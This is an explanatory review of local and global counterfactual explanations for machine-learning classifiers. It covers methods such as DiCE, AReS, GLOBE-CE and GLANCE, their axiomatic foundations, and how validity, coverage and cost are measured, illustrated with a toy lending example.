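# Global and local counterfactual explanations of machine-learning classifiers

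## What is a counterfactual explanation of a single decision?

A counterfactual explanation of an automated decision describes a change to the input that would have changed the decision. For example, if a bank's software rejects a loan application, the bank might tell the applicant that they would have got the loan with an annual income of £45,000 instead of £30,000. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give this example in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. They proposed counterfactuals as a way to explain a decision without describing the inside of the model, which may contain millions of interacting variables. They wanted the explanation to help the recipient understand the decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what to change before trying again.

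Such an explanation is local because it concerns one input. Researchers later began to look for global counterfactual explanations, each a small set of rules, changes or examples meant to cover everyone the model turned down. This report describes local explanations first because global ones build on them.

A classifier is a function, usually learned from past cases, that assigns each input to a class. In most of this literature, the inputs are rows of a table, and the columns, such as age, income and account balance, are the features. Many classifiers compute a score between 0 and 1 and compare it with a threshold, often 0.5. The decision boundary is the border in the space of possible inputs where the class switches. An affected input is one on the unwanted side of this boundary, and a counterfactual is an altered version of it that falls on the other side.

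For example, a simple lender might give each applicant an income score and a savings score, and accept anyone who scores at least 6 on either. Each point of change costs 1. The decision boundary is the corner-shaped edge of the region where both scores are below 6, and three applicants fall inside that region.

| Applicant | Income, savings | Cheapest counterfactual | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (5, 1) | (6, 1) | 1 |
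| B | (1, 5) | (1, 6) | 1 |
| C | (2, 2) | (6, 2) or (2, 6) | 4 |

C could reverse the rejection with either of two equally small changes. Adding two points to each score instead would take C to (4, 4), which is also a total change of 4 points, but C would still be rejected. A local counterfactual therefore need not be unique, even under a rule this simple, and a program that gives C only one has made a choice that neither the lender's rule nor the size of the changes determines.

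### The 2017 formulation

Wachter and colleagues treated the search for a counterfactual as an optimisation problem. In the notation of Wielopolski, Furman and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Perspectives*, the task is to find the x′ that minimises

d(x, x′) + λ · loss(h(x′), y′)

where x is the affected input, x′ a candidate counterfactual, h the classifier and y′ the desired prediction. The distance d(x, x′) grows with the size of the change. The loss grows as the classifier's output for x′ moves away from y′; Wachter and colleagues used the squared difference. The weight λ sets how much a failure to reach y′ counts against a larger change.

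Applicant C shows why λ matters. Let the loss be 1 for a rejection and 0 for an acceptance. Leaving C at (2, 2) then gives a total of λ, and moving C to (6, 2) gives a total of 4, so for any λ below 4 the "best" answer is to change nothing and leave C rejected. For A the same switch happens at λ = 1. No single small value suits everyone, and Wachter and colleagues therefore solve the problem, raise λ and solve it again until the prediction is close enough to the target. (Some later papers attach the weight to the distance term instead, and a larger weight then favours small changes over success.)

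The choice of d shapes the answer a good deal more than the choice of optimiser. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, their earlier grade average and their score on the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam. They then asked what would give each student an average prediction. With the ordinary squared distance, the answer for one above-average student moved the grade average from 3.7 to −1.6, an impossible value. Grade averages span a much narrower range than exam scores, so a change that is huge for a grade average looked cheap. The remedy was to divide the change in each feature k by that feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how widely it varies in the data, and to add up the results:

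d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

Under this distance, the same student keeps the 3.7 and only the exam score changes, from 48.0 to 32.4. Minimizing a sum of absolute differences tends to leave most features unchanged, which also makes the result easier to state in a sentence.

Wachter and colleagues searched by gradient descent, following the slope of the objective downhill from several random starting points. Parmentier and Vidal (2021), in *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles*, object that heuristics like this can miss the best counterfactual and can give the same person different answers on different runs. Their method handles classifiers that combine many decision trees, which have no slope to follow. It encodes the trees as a mixed-integer program, a set of linear or quadratic constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. A standard solver then finds a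 counterfactual that provably requires the smallest change. This took a few seconds for hundreds of trees and more than fifty features. An exact solver would determine how small a change C needs, but it would still have to break the tie between income and savings.

### What else a counterfactual needs

A counterfactual that is valid and requires only a small change can still be useless to the person who receives it. *Achieving Diversity in Counterfactual Explanations* (Laugel, Jeyasothy and colleagues, 2023) reviews other properties researchers have asked for and stresses that they conflict. For example, the sparsest counterfactual, which changes the fewest features, is often not the closest to the original input.

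Plausibility means that the counterfactual resembles real data. *FACE* (Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of implausible advice, in which a severely disabled applicant for life insurance is told to do more sport. Classifiers also tend to be unreliable where they have seen few cases, so an applicant who follows a counterfactual into such a region may get a loan and then default on it. FACE links neighbouring data points into a graph and makes each link longer where data are scarce. It then finds the shortest path from the original input to a point that the classifier accepts with enough confidence and that lies in a dense enough region. The counterfactual and every step on the path to it are therefore existing cases. The paper argues that the method is valuable in lending and insurance, but its experiments used only a toy dataset and images of handwritten digits.

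A more direct approach is to include plausibility in the objective. *Probabilistically Plausible Counterfactual Explanations with Normalizing Flows* (Wielopolski, Furman and colleagues, 2024) presents PPCEF, a method that adds the penalty max(δ − p(x′|y′), 0). Here p(x′|y′) is the estimated density of the desired class at x′, and the threshold δ comes from the median density over the training data. PPCEF estimates the density with a normalizing flow, a neural network that turns a simple distribution into a complicated one through reversible steps, so that the density at any point can be calculated. Once the density reaches δ, the penalty is zero and only distance matters. If hardly any accepted applicants combined an income score of 6 with a savings score of 1, PPCEF would steer A away from (6, 1) towards a combination that is farther from A's current scores but more common among accepted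 applicants.

A counterfactual is actionable if it changes only features that the person can alter, and only in directions in which they can alter them. Most methods express this as a constraint, which rules out changes such as a reduction in age. It is difficult to know what the constraints are. *FCx* (Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos, 2026) accepts hard constraints from users who know the domain and uses causal inference to derive softer ones from the dataset.

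Nobody outside can fully know what a given applicant finds easy, and this is the main argument for offering several counterfactuals that differ from one another. The best-known method for doing so is DiCE, which Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019) introduced in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*. It searches for k counterfactuals at once and extends the 2017 objective with a reward for diversity, the determinant of a matrix K with entries

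Kᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + dist(cᵢ, cⱼ))

For two counterfactuals the determinant equals 1 − 1/(1 + dist)². It is 0 when they coincide and approaches 1 as they move apart. C's two answers, (6, 2) and (2, 6), lie 8 points apart, so their determinant is about 0.99, which favors showing both. DiCE then makes the results sparser by restoring numerical features that changed only slightly to their original values, as long as the new prediction holds. On four datasets covering income, credit and bail, nearly all of DiCE's counterfactuals were valid, even when Mothilal and colleagues asked for ten per person. They also lay farther from the original input than those of methods without the diversity term, because DiCE searches more widely.

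A diverse set of counterfactuals can still include poor options. *P2CE* (de Oliveira, Valdrighi and Raimundo, 2026) uses a stricter criterion, requiring a set of non-dominated counterfactuals. One counterfactual dominates another if it is no worse on any measure of cost and better on at least one. For A, raising savings by 5 is dominated by raising income by 1, which is a smaller change and affects no more features. P2CE measures cost by the average change, the largest change and the number of features changed. It searches a grid of possible changes, abandoning any branch that cannot lead to an acceptable result, and discards candidates that an outlier detector rejects.

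Across six combinations of dataset and classifier, outliers made up between 1 and 11 per cent of P2CE's counterfactuals, against 20 to 93 per cent for a version of DiCE. The detector used to identify these outliers was closely related to the one inside P2CE, which favours P2CE, but the gap is wide. In one example from census data, a neural network had predicted a low income for an unmarried person without a degree who worked 30 hours a week. Two of DiCE's four counterfactuals had this person working 97 hours. P2CE suggested a 52-hour week, a degree, or a capital gain of 7,520 with a 36-hour week, and in all three the person was also married. These counterfactuals count as plausible because such people are common in the data, but they are odd advice on how to earn more, and only an actionability constraint would have removed them.

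### What one counterfactual establishes

A counterfactual is exactly true of the classifier, because someone altered the input, ran the model and got the other answer. If the search was exact, no smaller change would have worked. Both facts concern the classifier near one input, but people tend to infer more from them.

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and a balance of $4,000, whom a bank advises to raise her balance to $14,000. She plans to earn $5,000 more a year, save it, and reapply at 34. Her plan assumes that a higher income won't count against her and that the advice will still hold when she is two years older. She may also assume that similar applicants get similar advice. With a complicated classifier such as a random forest, all of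 these assumptions can be false even though the counterfactual is formally correct, and she could not tell this from the explanation.

Even when a lender's rule is simple, A's explanation alone does not reveal the rule or how it treats B. Suppose a rival lender accepts anyone for whom twice the income score plus the savings score is at least 13. It would give A the same explanation as the original lender, (6, 1) at a cost of 1. But the rival would turn A down again if A's savings fell to 0 in the meantime, whereas at the original lender savings would no longer matter. B would need one more point of savings at the original lender and three more points of income at the rival.

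Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, describe the same limit in logical terms. They find that nearly all existing methods return new feature values that flip the decision when substituted into the one input being explained. A stronger condition would require every input with those values to receive a different prediction. To address this limit, Günther and colleagues propose that the provider state each explanation's scope. Their sample card, for a decision tree trained on German credit data, includes advice to raise savings to 100 Deutschmarks and a note that this advice holds only while the applicant opens no checking account.

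The same caution applies to evidence of discrimination. In the law school example, the counterfactuals for black students included a change of race, which shows that those predictions depended on race. The counterfactuals for white students did not change race, but Wachter and colleagues warn against concluding that race was irrelevant to those predictions, since a counterfactual shows only some of the facts a decision depends on.

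### Changing the prediction and changing the world

The 2017 formulation treats each feature as if it could change while the others stayed the same. Wachter and colleagues did this knowingly, because accurate causal models are hard to build and one of their purposes, helping people spot errors in their data, doesn't require one. The assumption becomes a problem when the recipient treats the counterfactual as a plan for getting a different decision.

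*Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) gives the example of a lender that approves a loan when salary plus five times the bank balance reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 has a total of $200,000, so the nearest counterfactuals are a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But if people save 30 per cent of their salary, a raise to $85,000 also adds $3,000 to the balance, and 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000. The applicant therefore needs a raise of only $10,000, rather than the $25,000 implied by the counterfactual. Following a counterfactual can also fail to help. For example, if a farming team moves its rice paddy uphill to match the altitude in a counterfactual, the air is also colder, and the predicted yield may not improve. Karimi and colleagues prove that changing only the listed features is generally guaranteed to produce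 the counterfactual only if those features have no causal effect on any others. They propose searching for the set of interventions that takes the least effort while accounting for downstream effects, which requires the causal model that Wachter and colleagues had hoped to do without.

A plan that reliably flips the prediction may still leave the real condition that the model predicts unchanged. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) distinguishes acceptance, a change in the model's decision, from improvement, a change in that condition. For example, an applicant might open dummy credit card accounts to raise a credit score (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026, *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*) without becoming more able to repay.

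Avasarala and colleagues show where this comes from in a model with a linear score and quadratic costs. The recommended action there is

a* = (κ/2) C⁻¹ Gₓ w

where w holds the weights of the score, Gₓ describes how a change to one feature spreads to the others, C holds the costs and κ scales the effort. The effect of the action on the true outcome appears nowhere in the formula. People therefore put their effort into whatever moves the score cheaply, whether or not it makes them better borrowers. If enough of them do so, the score predicts repayment less well, the lender retrains it, and the advice that earlier applicants followed may no longer work for the next one.

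## What does a global counterfactual explanation summarise?

A lender that turns down 10,000 applicants could compute a local counterfactual for each of them, but a list of 10,000 counterfactuals would not be a summary. Huang, Kosan and colleagues (2022), in *Global Counterfactual Explainer for Graph Neural Networks*, point out that the number of local counterfactuals grows in proportion to the dataset, until there are too many to take in. They also note that a local method is already a kind of global rule, since it returns a counterfactual for any input. But this rule may be a whole optimisation algorithm, which tells a reader nothing about the classifier's general behaviour.

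Ley, Mishra and Magazzeni (2022), in *Global Counterfactual Explanations*, warn that one person's counterfactual may suggest that a credit model is unbiased when there is a net bias across all applicants. Suppose a lender accepts anyone with an income score or a savings score of at least 6. Among rejected women, 90% score 2 for both income and savings, and 10% score 5 for income and 1 for savings. Among rejected men, the proportions are reversed. A woman and a man who both score 5 for income and 1 for savings would get the same explanation, which is to raise income by 1. That explanation doesn't show that rejected women need 3.7 points of change on average and rejected men only 1.3. Ley, Mishra and Magazzeni (2023), in *GLOBE-CE*, call a gap like this a recourse bias.

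The best change for a whole group may not be among its members' local counterfactuals, so summarising those counterfactuals can miss it. The smallest changes for A, B and C are, respectively, one point of income, one point of savings, and four points of either. None of these works for all three applicants. Raising income by 5 does, although it is nobody's smallest change. *GLANCE* (Kavouras, Psaroudaki and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point with two applicants and a straight decision boundary. The smallest action that works for both is a compromise between their individual best actions and is optimal for neither.

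### Five forms of summary

Researchers agree that a global explanation should be short, but they disagree about what it should contain. Most proposals take one of five forms.

| Form | Example for A, B and C | Question |
|---|---|---|
| If-then rules | If income is 5, raise it to 6; if savings are 5, raise them to 6; if both are below 5, raise income to 6. | Who should change what? |
| One fixed action | Everyone raises income by 5. | What single change works for everyone? |
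| One direction, individual amounts | Everyone raises income: A by 1, B by 5, C by 4. | How far does each person have to go along one route? |
| A small set of actions | Raise income by 1 or raise savings by 4, whichever works. | Which few options leave everyone with one that works? |
| Representative examples | Accepted applicants at (6, 2) and (2, 6). | What do accepted cases close to the rejected ones look like? |

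*Beyond Individualized Recourse* (Rawal and Lakkaraju, 2020) introduced AReS, the best-known rule-based method. In AReS, an outer condition selects a subgroup and inner rules state what its members should change. *Counterfactual Explanation Trees* (Kanamori, Takagi and colleagues, 2022) assigns actions with a decision tree, so a reader can see why each person gets a particular action and the reasons never conflict.

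The next two forms differ by one symbol. In *Unifying Perspectives*, Furman, Wielopolski and colleagues write a fixed action as

x′ = x + d

and a direction with individual amounts as

x′ = x + k · d

where everyone shares the vector d but each person has their own k. GLOBE-CE uses the second form. Ley and colleagues defend it on the grounds that a reader can interpret a range of amounts fairly easily, but not a range of directions.

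Kavouras and colleagues object that a direction has no end point, so a person told to "raise income" doesn't know when to stop. In the 2026 version of their paper, they turned GLOBE-CE's directions into actions with definite end points on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants in the United States. This produced 67 actions, whereas their own method, GLANCE, produced three. The comparison is fair if the reader wants a list of things to do, but a fixed action hides how far each person is from acceptance, which a direction preserves. If everyone has to raise income by 5 points, a reader can't tell that A needed only one. The two methods solve different problems, and counting actions favours GLANCE because it was designed to return few of them.

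A small set of actions does not specify who should take which one. The 2024 version of *GLANCE* distinguishes implicit explanations, where each person takes the easiest action that works for them, from explicit ones, which divide people into groups by their features and assign one action to each group. The set of actions in the table is implicit, so B would have to find out that raising income by 1 fails. The if-then rules are explicit, so B could look up which action to take.

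Examples are useful when the data has no columns to write rules about. Huang and colleagues explain classifiers of graphs, such as molecules, and judge that rules in the form of short decision trees would be hard to extend to such data. Their method returns a small set of graphs that the classifier accepts and matches each rejected graph with the nearest one. In their illustration, a classifier labels formaldehyde as mutagenic (able to cause genetic mutations). Replacing a hydrogen atom with a hydroxyl group turns it into formic acid, which the classifier labels as non-mutagenic. Readers have to infer a general rule from such examples themselves. Huang and colleagues hope that a chemist could do this from a few of them, and infer, for instance, that any molecule with a carbon-oxygen double bond needs a hydroxyl group to be non-mutagenic.

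### All affected inputs or one group

A global explanation is meant to apply to all affected inputs, and a group explanation to a subgroup of them. Warren (2023), in *Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI*, gives the example of patients who share a repeating pattern of illness. A single counterfactual for all of them could show the pattern, and it would not need to apply to anyone else.

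Furman, Wielopolski and colleagues put all the levels on one scale by counting the distinct vectors d. One vector for everybody is a global explanation, one per input is local, and anything in between is group-wise. They applied their method to applicants for home equity lines of credit, allowing changes to only five indicators that people can alter fairly quickly. The method sorted the applicants into six groups of very different sizes. The main change was having more credit accounts in good standing for some groups and reducing revolving debt for others.

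This scale is hard to apply because most methods described as global also return several rules or actions, so they too divide the population. *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz et al., 2026), a software library and benchmark, classifies GLANCE as global when it runs with one group and as group-wise when it runs with several. It classifies AReS as global, although each AReS rule applies to a subgroup. It classifies T-CREx as group-wise, although *Counterfactual Metarules for Local and Global Recourse* (Bewley, Amoukou et al., 2024) presented it as a rule-based method for the local and global levels.

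It helps to ask which population a summary has to serve. If six rules together should serve every rejected applicant, they form one global explanation made up of six group explanations. Users of AReS can choose the groups by specifying features such as race or gender, or they can let AReS find subgroups itself. Groups chosen by the user allow a direct comparison between, say, men and women, while a subgroup that AReS finds may include both.

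This also explains an apparent disagreement about fairness. Furman, Wielopolski and colleagues rate global explanations as weak for fairness analysis and group-wise ones as strong, based on earlier literature rather than measurement. But Rawal and Lakkaraju built a global method partly to show how recourse differs between racial groups. A global set of rules can show such a difference if it has a separate entry for each group, which a single vector for everyone lacks.

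### What people could do and what the classifier does

All five forms summarise recourse, meaning what rejected people could do to be accepted, rather than what separates one class from the rest. The rival lender from the earlier example accepts anyone for whom twice the income score plus the savings score is at least 13. Raising income by 5 would get A, B and C accepted there too, so the same recourse summary holds for two lenders with different rules. Conversely, the first lender's complete rule is that it rejects exactly those people whose scores are both below 6, but this doesn't show whether rejected applicants typically miss by one point or by five.

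Some researchers use "global" in this second sense. *Towards Global Counterfactual-Based Self-Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2026), for example, uses it for counterfactuals that capture decision-making principles shared across graphs. Amgoud and Cooper give a much more exact account. They treat an explanation as a set of feature values E, which is a necessary reason if the decision would have been different without it, and a sufficient reason if the decision would have been different with it. Their example is a classifier that decides where to take a friend, given the temperature and the friend's favourite activity.

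| | Climbing | Reading | Skiing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hot** | beach | beach | beach |
| **Mild** | mountain | cinema | cinema |
| **Freezing** | cinema | cinema | mountain |

"Hot" is a global necessary reason for the beach because every beach case is hot. Any case that isn't hot is therefore classified as something else. The mountain and the cinema have no global necessary reason, because no temperature or activity is common to all the cases of either one.

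The local version considers only cases that differ from the given one in the values under discussion. When the day is mild and the friend likes climbing, "mild" and "climbing" are each local necessary reasons, because changing either one alone, to any other value, rules out the mountain. When the day is freezing and the friend likes reading, there is no local necessary reason either. The cinema remains the answer if the temperature alone changes to mild, if the activity alone changes to climbing, or if they change to mild and skiing together.

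Sufficient reasons concern values that would produce a different decision. "Hot" is a global sufficient reason against the cinema, since no hot case leads there. Ordinary local counterfactuals are a weaker, local kind of reason, which Amgoud and Cooper call credulous. On a freezing day, "skiing" is such a reason for the friend who likes reading. Replacing "reading" with "skiing" would send this friend to the mountain instead, but on a mild day a friend who likes skiing still goes to the cinema.

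Amgoud and Cooper define the types through nine axioms. Three are general: Success (every case gets at least one explanation), Non-Triviality (no explanation is empty) and Equivalence (cases with the same decision get the same explanations). The other six are explained below as they come up.

| Type | Axioms that characterise it | Always exists? |
|---|---|---|
| Global necessary | Non-Triviality; Coreness (E contains only values that every member of the class has) | No |
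| Local necessary | Feasibility (E is part of the case); Sceptical Validity (changing exactly the values in E, to anything else, changes the class) | No |
| Global sufficient | Strong Validity (every case containing E has a different class) | Yes |
| Local sufficient, sceptical | Strong Validity; Novelty (the case has none of the values in E) | No |
| Local sufficient, credulous | Novelty; Weak Validity (putting E into this case changes its class) | Yes |

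A method satisfies the axioms in a row if and only if everything it returns is of that type.

Amgoud and Cooper also prove that no method can satisfy certain combinations of axioms for every classifier. They list seven such combinations, all including Success. Three combine Success with the axioms of a type marked "No" in the table. Two more are close to contradictions in terms. An explanation can't consist of both the case's own values and entirely new ones unless it is empty, and putting a case's own values back into it can't change the decision.

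The last two combinations bear on the difference between global and local explanations. They show that a method can't always return a non-empty explanation, give the same explanations to everyone with the same decision, and also fit each explanation to the person. One way to fit the person is to use only their own values. Reading on a freezing day and skiing on a mild day both lead to the cinema but have no value in common, so only an empty explanation could be part of both. The other way is to use only values the person doesn't have. This can also fail, because the members of a class may between them have every possible value, which leaves none that is new to all of them.

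Global sufficient reasons always exist because any complete case from another class counts as one, even if the person already has half of its values. They are also more numerous than global necessary reasons. The beach has one global necessary reason but eight global sufficient ones ("mild", "freezing" and the six complete cases that don't lead to the beach). Amgoud and Cooper conclude that necessary reasons suit human readers better when they exist, but they base this on earlier cognitive research and did not test it on readers.

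These definitions are much stricter than those behind AReS or GLANCE. A global reason must hold for every possible input, including combinations that never occur, and a single exception defeats it, whereas a recourse summary concerns the affected inputs in a dataset and can fail for some of them. Global reasons are also harder to check. Running the classifier on one altered input is enough to verify a credulous reason, but verifying a global reason means ruling out exceptions across all possible inputs. Amgoud and Cooper prove that this is co-NP-complete even for classifiers written as logical formulas, so no known method is fast in the worst case. With dozens of features, there may often be no single value that all rejected applicants share, and the strict summary would then be empty.

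### Who needs which summary

The person affected mostly needs a local explanation. "Raise income by 5" would work for A but require five times the necessary change. A global summary can still provide a local explanation if it includes a way to look one up. For instance, T-CREx describes the inputs for which each of its rules is best, so Bewley and colleagues can find an individual's explanation almost instantly.

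Developers and auditors have to judge a model before it affects anyone. Rawal and Lakkaraju argue that local methods can help people after deployment but can't help decision makers settle whether a model is good enough to deploy. A recourse summary split by subgroup would show an auditor whether one group has to do more than another. A developer who suspects that the model has learned the wrong rule needs a summary of its logic, because different rules can lead to the same recourse, as with the two lenders.

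A policy-maker may want one measure for a whole population, such as a savings scheme for people whom lenders reject. Kavouras and colleagues recommend implicit explanations for a single policy that covers everyone affected, and explicit ones for policies aimed at particular subgroups. The choice between a fixed action and a direction depends on whether the policy can treat people differently. A fixed action that raises the income scores of A, B and C by 5 each takes 15 points in total, while a direction that raises each score only as much as needed takes 10.

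## How are validity, coverage, cost and interpretability measured?

For a single input x and its counterfactual x′, validity is 1 if the classifier gives x′ the desired prediction and 0 if it doesn't. Cost is the distance d(x, x′), and sparsity is the number of features that differ between x and x′.

A summary needs more measures because it can work for some people and fail for others. Kavouras and colleagues define them for GLANCE, whose summaries are sets of actions. Each affected input x takes the cheapest action in the set S that works for it, at a cost of

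rc(S, x) = min { cost(a, x) : a ∈ S and h(a(x)) = 1 }

where a(x) is the altered input and 1 is the desired prediction. Let N be the number of affected inputs, and F the set of those for which at least one action works. Then

effectiveness(S) = |F| / N

average cost(S) = (1 / |F|) · Σ rc(S, x), summed over the inputs in F

size(S) = the number of actions in S

The set "raise income by 1 or raise savings by 4" contains two actions, so its size is 2. A uses the first action at a cost of 1, and B and C use the second at a cost of 4, so the effectiveness is 100% and the average cost is 3.

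These figures assume that each person chooses their own action. *Fairness Aware Counterfactuals for Subgroups* (Kavouras et al., 2023), which presents the FACTS auditing method, defines micro-effectiveness as the share of a group that can succeed through some action in the set, and macro-effectiveness as the largest share that can succeed through the same action. In the example, macro-effectiveness is only 67%, because raising savings by 4 works for B and C but leaves A with a savings score of 5. Macro-effectiveness is the relevant figure when an organisation applies a single measure, such as a training programme, to everybody.

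### What counts as covered

Most papers on global explanations report coverage, but they count different things. Suppose a lender rejects 100 applicants, and a summary consists of one rule: if savings are below 500, raise them to at least 2,000. Eighty of the applicants have savings below 500. All 80 make the change, and the lender then accepts 60.

Calculating three of the measures in use requires more facts. Suppose that 70 of the 100 applicants lie within a permitted distance of an example of an accepted applicant. Suppose also that 50 of 1,000 past cases had savings of at least 2,000, and that the classifier accepts 45 of those 50.

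| Measure | What it counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| "Cover" in AReS | Affected applicants who meet a rule's conditions | 80 |
| "Incorrect recourse" in AReS | Those who follow the rule and are still rejected | 20 |
| "Recourse accuracy" in AReS | Share of all affected applicants whom the rule gets accepted | 60% |
| "Coverage" in GLOBE-CE, "effectiveness" in GLANCE | The same share | 60% |
| Validity | Share of the attempted changes that succeed | 75% |
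| "Coverage" for graphs | Share of affected inputs close enough to an accepted example | 70% |
| "Feasibility" in T-CREx | Share of past cases inside the target region | 5% |
| "Accuracy" in T-CREx | Share of the cases in that region that the classifier accepts | 90% |

In the terms used here, the rule has an applicability of 80% and a coverage of 60%. Comparing AReS's cover with GLOBE-CE's coverage would therefore mean comparing 80% with 60% for the same rule. Ley and colleagues note in an appendix that their coverage corresponds to AReS's recourse accuracy. The 60% for GLANCE assumes that the 20 applicants the rule doesn't apply to do nothing. GLANCE's actions have no conditions, so all 100 applicants could try the change and a few more might succeed.

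Rawal and Lakkaraju count incorrect recourses for each rule and add the counts, so a person who meets the conditions of two failing rules is counted twice. This makes little difference in their data, where only 0.5 to 1.5% of people met the conditions of more than one rule.

The coverage measure for graphs differs most from the others. Huang and colleagues define coverage as the share of rejected graphs whose distance to the nearest example in the summary is at most a threshold θ. The classifier accepts every example in the summary, so enough edits could turn any rejected graph into an accepted one. A single accepted graph would therefore have 100% coverage under GLOBE-CE's definition. The threshold restricts coverage to changes small enough to be worth considering.

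The distance between two graphs is the smallest number of edits that turns one into the other, divided by the total number of nodes and edges in both. Formaldehyde becomes formic acid in three edits: relabel a hydrogen atom as oxygen, add a hydrogen atom, and bond it to that oxygen. Together the molecules have 9 atoms and 7 bonds, so the distance is 3/16, or about 0.19. Formic acid therefore covers formaldehyde if the distance threshold θ is 0.2 but not if it is 0.1.

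T-CREx scores a region instead of a change. Bewley and colleagues define the two scores for a region R as

feasibility(R) = P(x ∈ R)

accuracy(R) = P(f(x) is a desired output | x ∈ R)

and estimate both from existing cases. Neither formula refers to the affected inputs or to what happens when they move. An accuracy of 90% means that the classifier accepts 90% of the cases already in the region. Someone who makes the smallest possible change will stop at the region's edge, where the success rate could be lower.

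The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) groups the AReS and graph definitions under one entry for coverage in its catalogue of explanation metrics. The entry describes coverage as the fraction of inputs for which a method provides a valid result. It deliberately leaves "valid result" broad, so a coverage figure is hard to interpret without the paper's own definition.

### Why a low average cost can mislead

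GLANCE, GLOBE-CE and AReS average cost over only the people whose prediction changed. A summary that helps only people who were nearly accepted can therefore have a much lower average cost than one that also helps people further from acceptance.

| Summary | Who gets accepted | Coverage | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise income by 1 | A | 33% | 1 |
| Raise income by 5 | A, B, C | 100% | 5 |
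| Raise income by 1 or savings by 1 | A, B | 67% | 1 |
| Raise income by 1, savings by 1 or income by 4 | A, B, C | 100% | 2 |

The last row adds an option to the row above it. C is now accepted and no one else's cost rises, but the average cost doubles.

With real data, a summary that has a low average cost can also work for few people. In one test by Kavouras and colleagues on census data, the average cost was 1.0 for a faster version of AReS and 4.9 for GLANCE. But the AReS summary worked for 6% of the affected people, while GLANCE's worked for nearly all of them.

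One remedy is to report a curve instead of an average. For every budget c, FACTS computes the share of a group that can succeed with actions costing at most c. The curve also gives the budget needed to reach a chosen share. In an example from Kavouras and colleagues, a company's software turns down ten employees for promotion, five from each of two racial groups. The mean cost of reversing the decision is 2 for the first group and 2.2 for the second, but the second group's mean is higher only because one person has a cost of 6. Within a budget of 2, 80% of the second group can succeed, compared with 60% of the first.

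GLOBE-CE produces a curve of coverage against cost by moving inputs further along a shared direction. On German credit data, Ley and colleagues found that changes to account status alone covered 81.2% of affected inputs at an average cost of 1.00. Adding changes to telephone and employment raised coverage to 93.9% and the average cost to 1.12. The last 10.2% of inputs to be covered had an average cost of 1.95, which the overall average does not show. Ley and colleagues prefer these curves to a single weight λ that trades coverage against cost, because a fixed weight values each percentage point of coverage equally at every level of cost.

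Another remedy is to compare methods at similar coverage. In the 2024 version of *GLANCE*, Kavouras and colleagues lowered their method's coverage towards that of each rival. With a neural network trained on credit card defaults, the faster AReS covered 19% of affected people at an average cost of 1.0, while GLANCE covered all of them at 1.2. Lowering GLANCE's coverage to about 22% reduced its average cost to 0.3. This comparison is fairer because both methods can pick the easy cases, although they may not pick the same people.

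A third option is to set a minimum effectiveness. The 2026 version of *GLANCE* treats any summary below 80% as impractical, whereas Ley and colleagues had flagged only results below 10%. The minimum affects how methods compare. In the 2024 version, one variant of GLANCE was at least as good as its rivals on both effectiveness and cost, and better on one of them, in 39 of 72 comparisons (54%). When Kavouras and colleagues excluded results below 80%, including one at 79.6%, the share rose to 32 of 45 (71%).

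The average can also include everyone if, as in FACTS, anyone for whom no action works is assigned a maximum cost. The ranking then depends on that maximum. If it is 10, "raise income by 1" has an average cost of (1 + 10 + 10)/3 = 7 for the three applicants, which is worse than the 5 for "raise income by 5". With any maximum below 7, the order reverses. Huang and colleagues don't need such a penalty, because every rejected graph has a nearest example and they can take the mean or median distance over all rejected graphs.

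Averages can also vary with the sample, so Kavouras and colleagues ran each method on five splits of the data. They call a method unreliable if, across the splits, the standard deviation of its effectiveness exceeds 5 percentage points or that of its cost exceeds half the average cost.

### What one unit of cost means

Costs need a common unit to combine changes in features as different as income and employment status. AReS divides each numerical feature into bins and assigns a cost of 1 to a move to the next bin or a change from one category to another. GLOBE-CE and GLANCE use ten bins of equal width but allow fractions, so a move of half a bin costs 0.5.

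If incomes in a dataset run from 0 to 200,000, each of ten equal bins is 20,000 wide. In AReS, a raise from 39,000 to 41,000 has a cost of 1 because it crosses a bin edge, while a raise from 21,000 to 39,000 has a cost of 0 because it stays within one bin. The costs are 0.1 and 0.9 if measured in fractions of a bin width. Ley and colleagues also object that an AReS rule for moving people from one bin to another implies that any point in the first bin can move to any point in the second, which nobody has checked.

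Both GLOBE-CE and GLANCE call the unit a decile, but it covers a tenth of the feature's range, while a true decile contains a tenth of the people. If 90% of people earn less than 40,000, someone could move from the bottom to above 90% of the population in 2 units. With true deciles, the same move would take 9. Equal-width bins therefore assign low costs to large relative gains on any feature with a few extreme values. Bewley and colleagues avoid this when they compare distances by adding up how many percentiles a person moves on each feature.

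T-CREx minimises a cost equal to the number of features that must change minus the feasibility of the target region. Feasibility is at most 1, so it mostly breaks ties between regions that require the same number of changes. The size of each change does not affect the cost.

A flat rate also treats all features as equally hard to change. In the German credit data, getting a telephone costs as much as changing employment status. Rawal and Lakkaraju propose learning a difficulty βᵢ for each feature i by asking experts which of two features is harder to change. They use the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to turn pairwise comparisons into scores:

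P(i is harder than j) = exp(βᵢ) / (exp(βᵢ) + exp(βⱼ))

If three quarters of the experts say that income is harder to change than the number of bank accounts, income's score is higher by ln 3, or about 1.1. In their experiments, Rawal and Lakkaraju drew the comparison probabilities at random instead of asking experts, so their cost figures show how well AReS minimises a given set of costs, but not how hard the changes really are.

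AReS also minimises a different cost from the one it reports. Its search sums costs over rules, so a rule that applies to one person counts as much as a rule that applies to 500, whereas the reported cost is an average over people.

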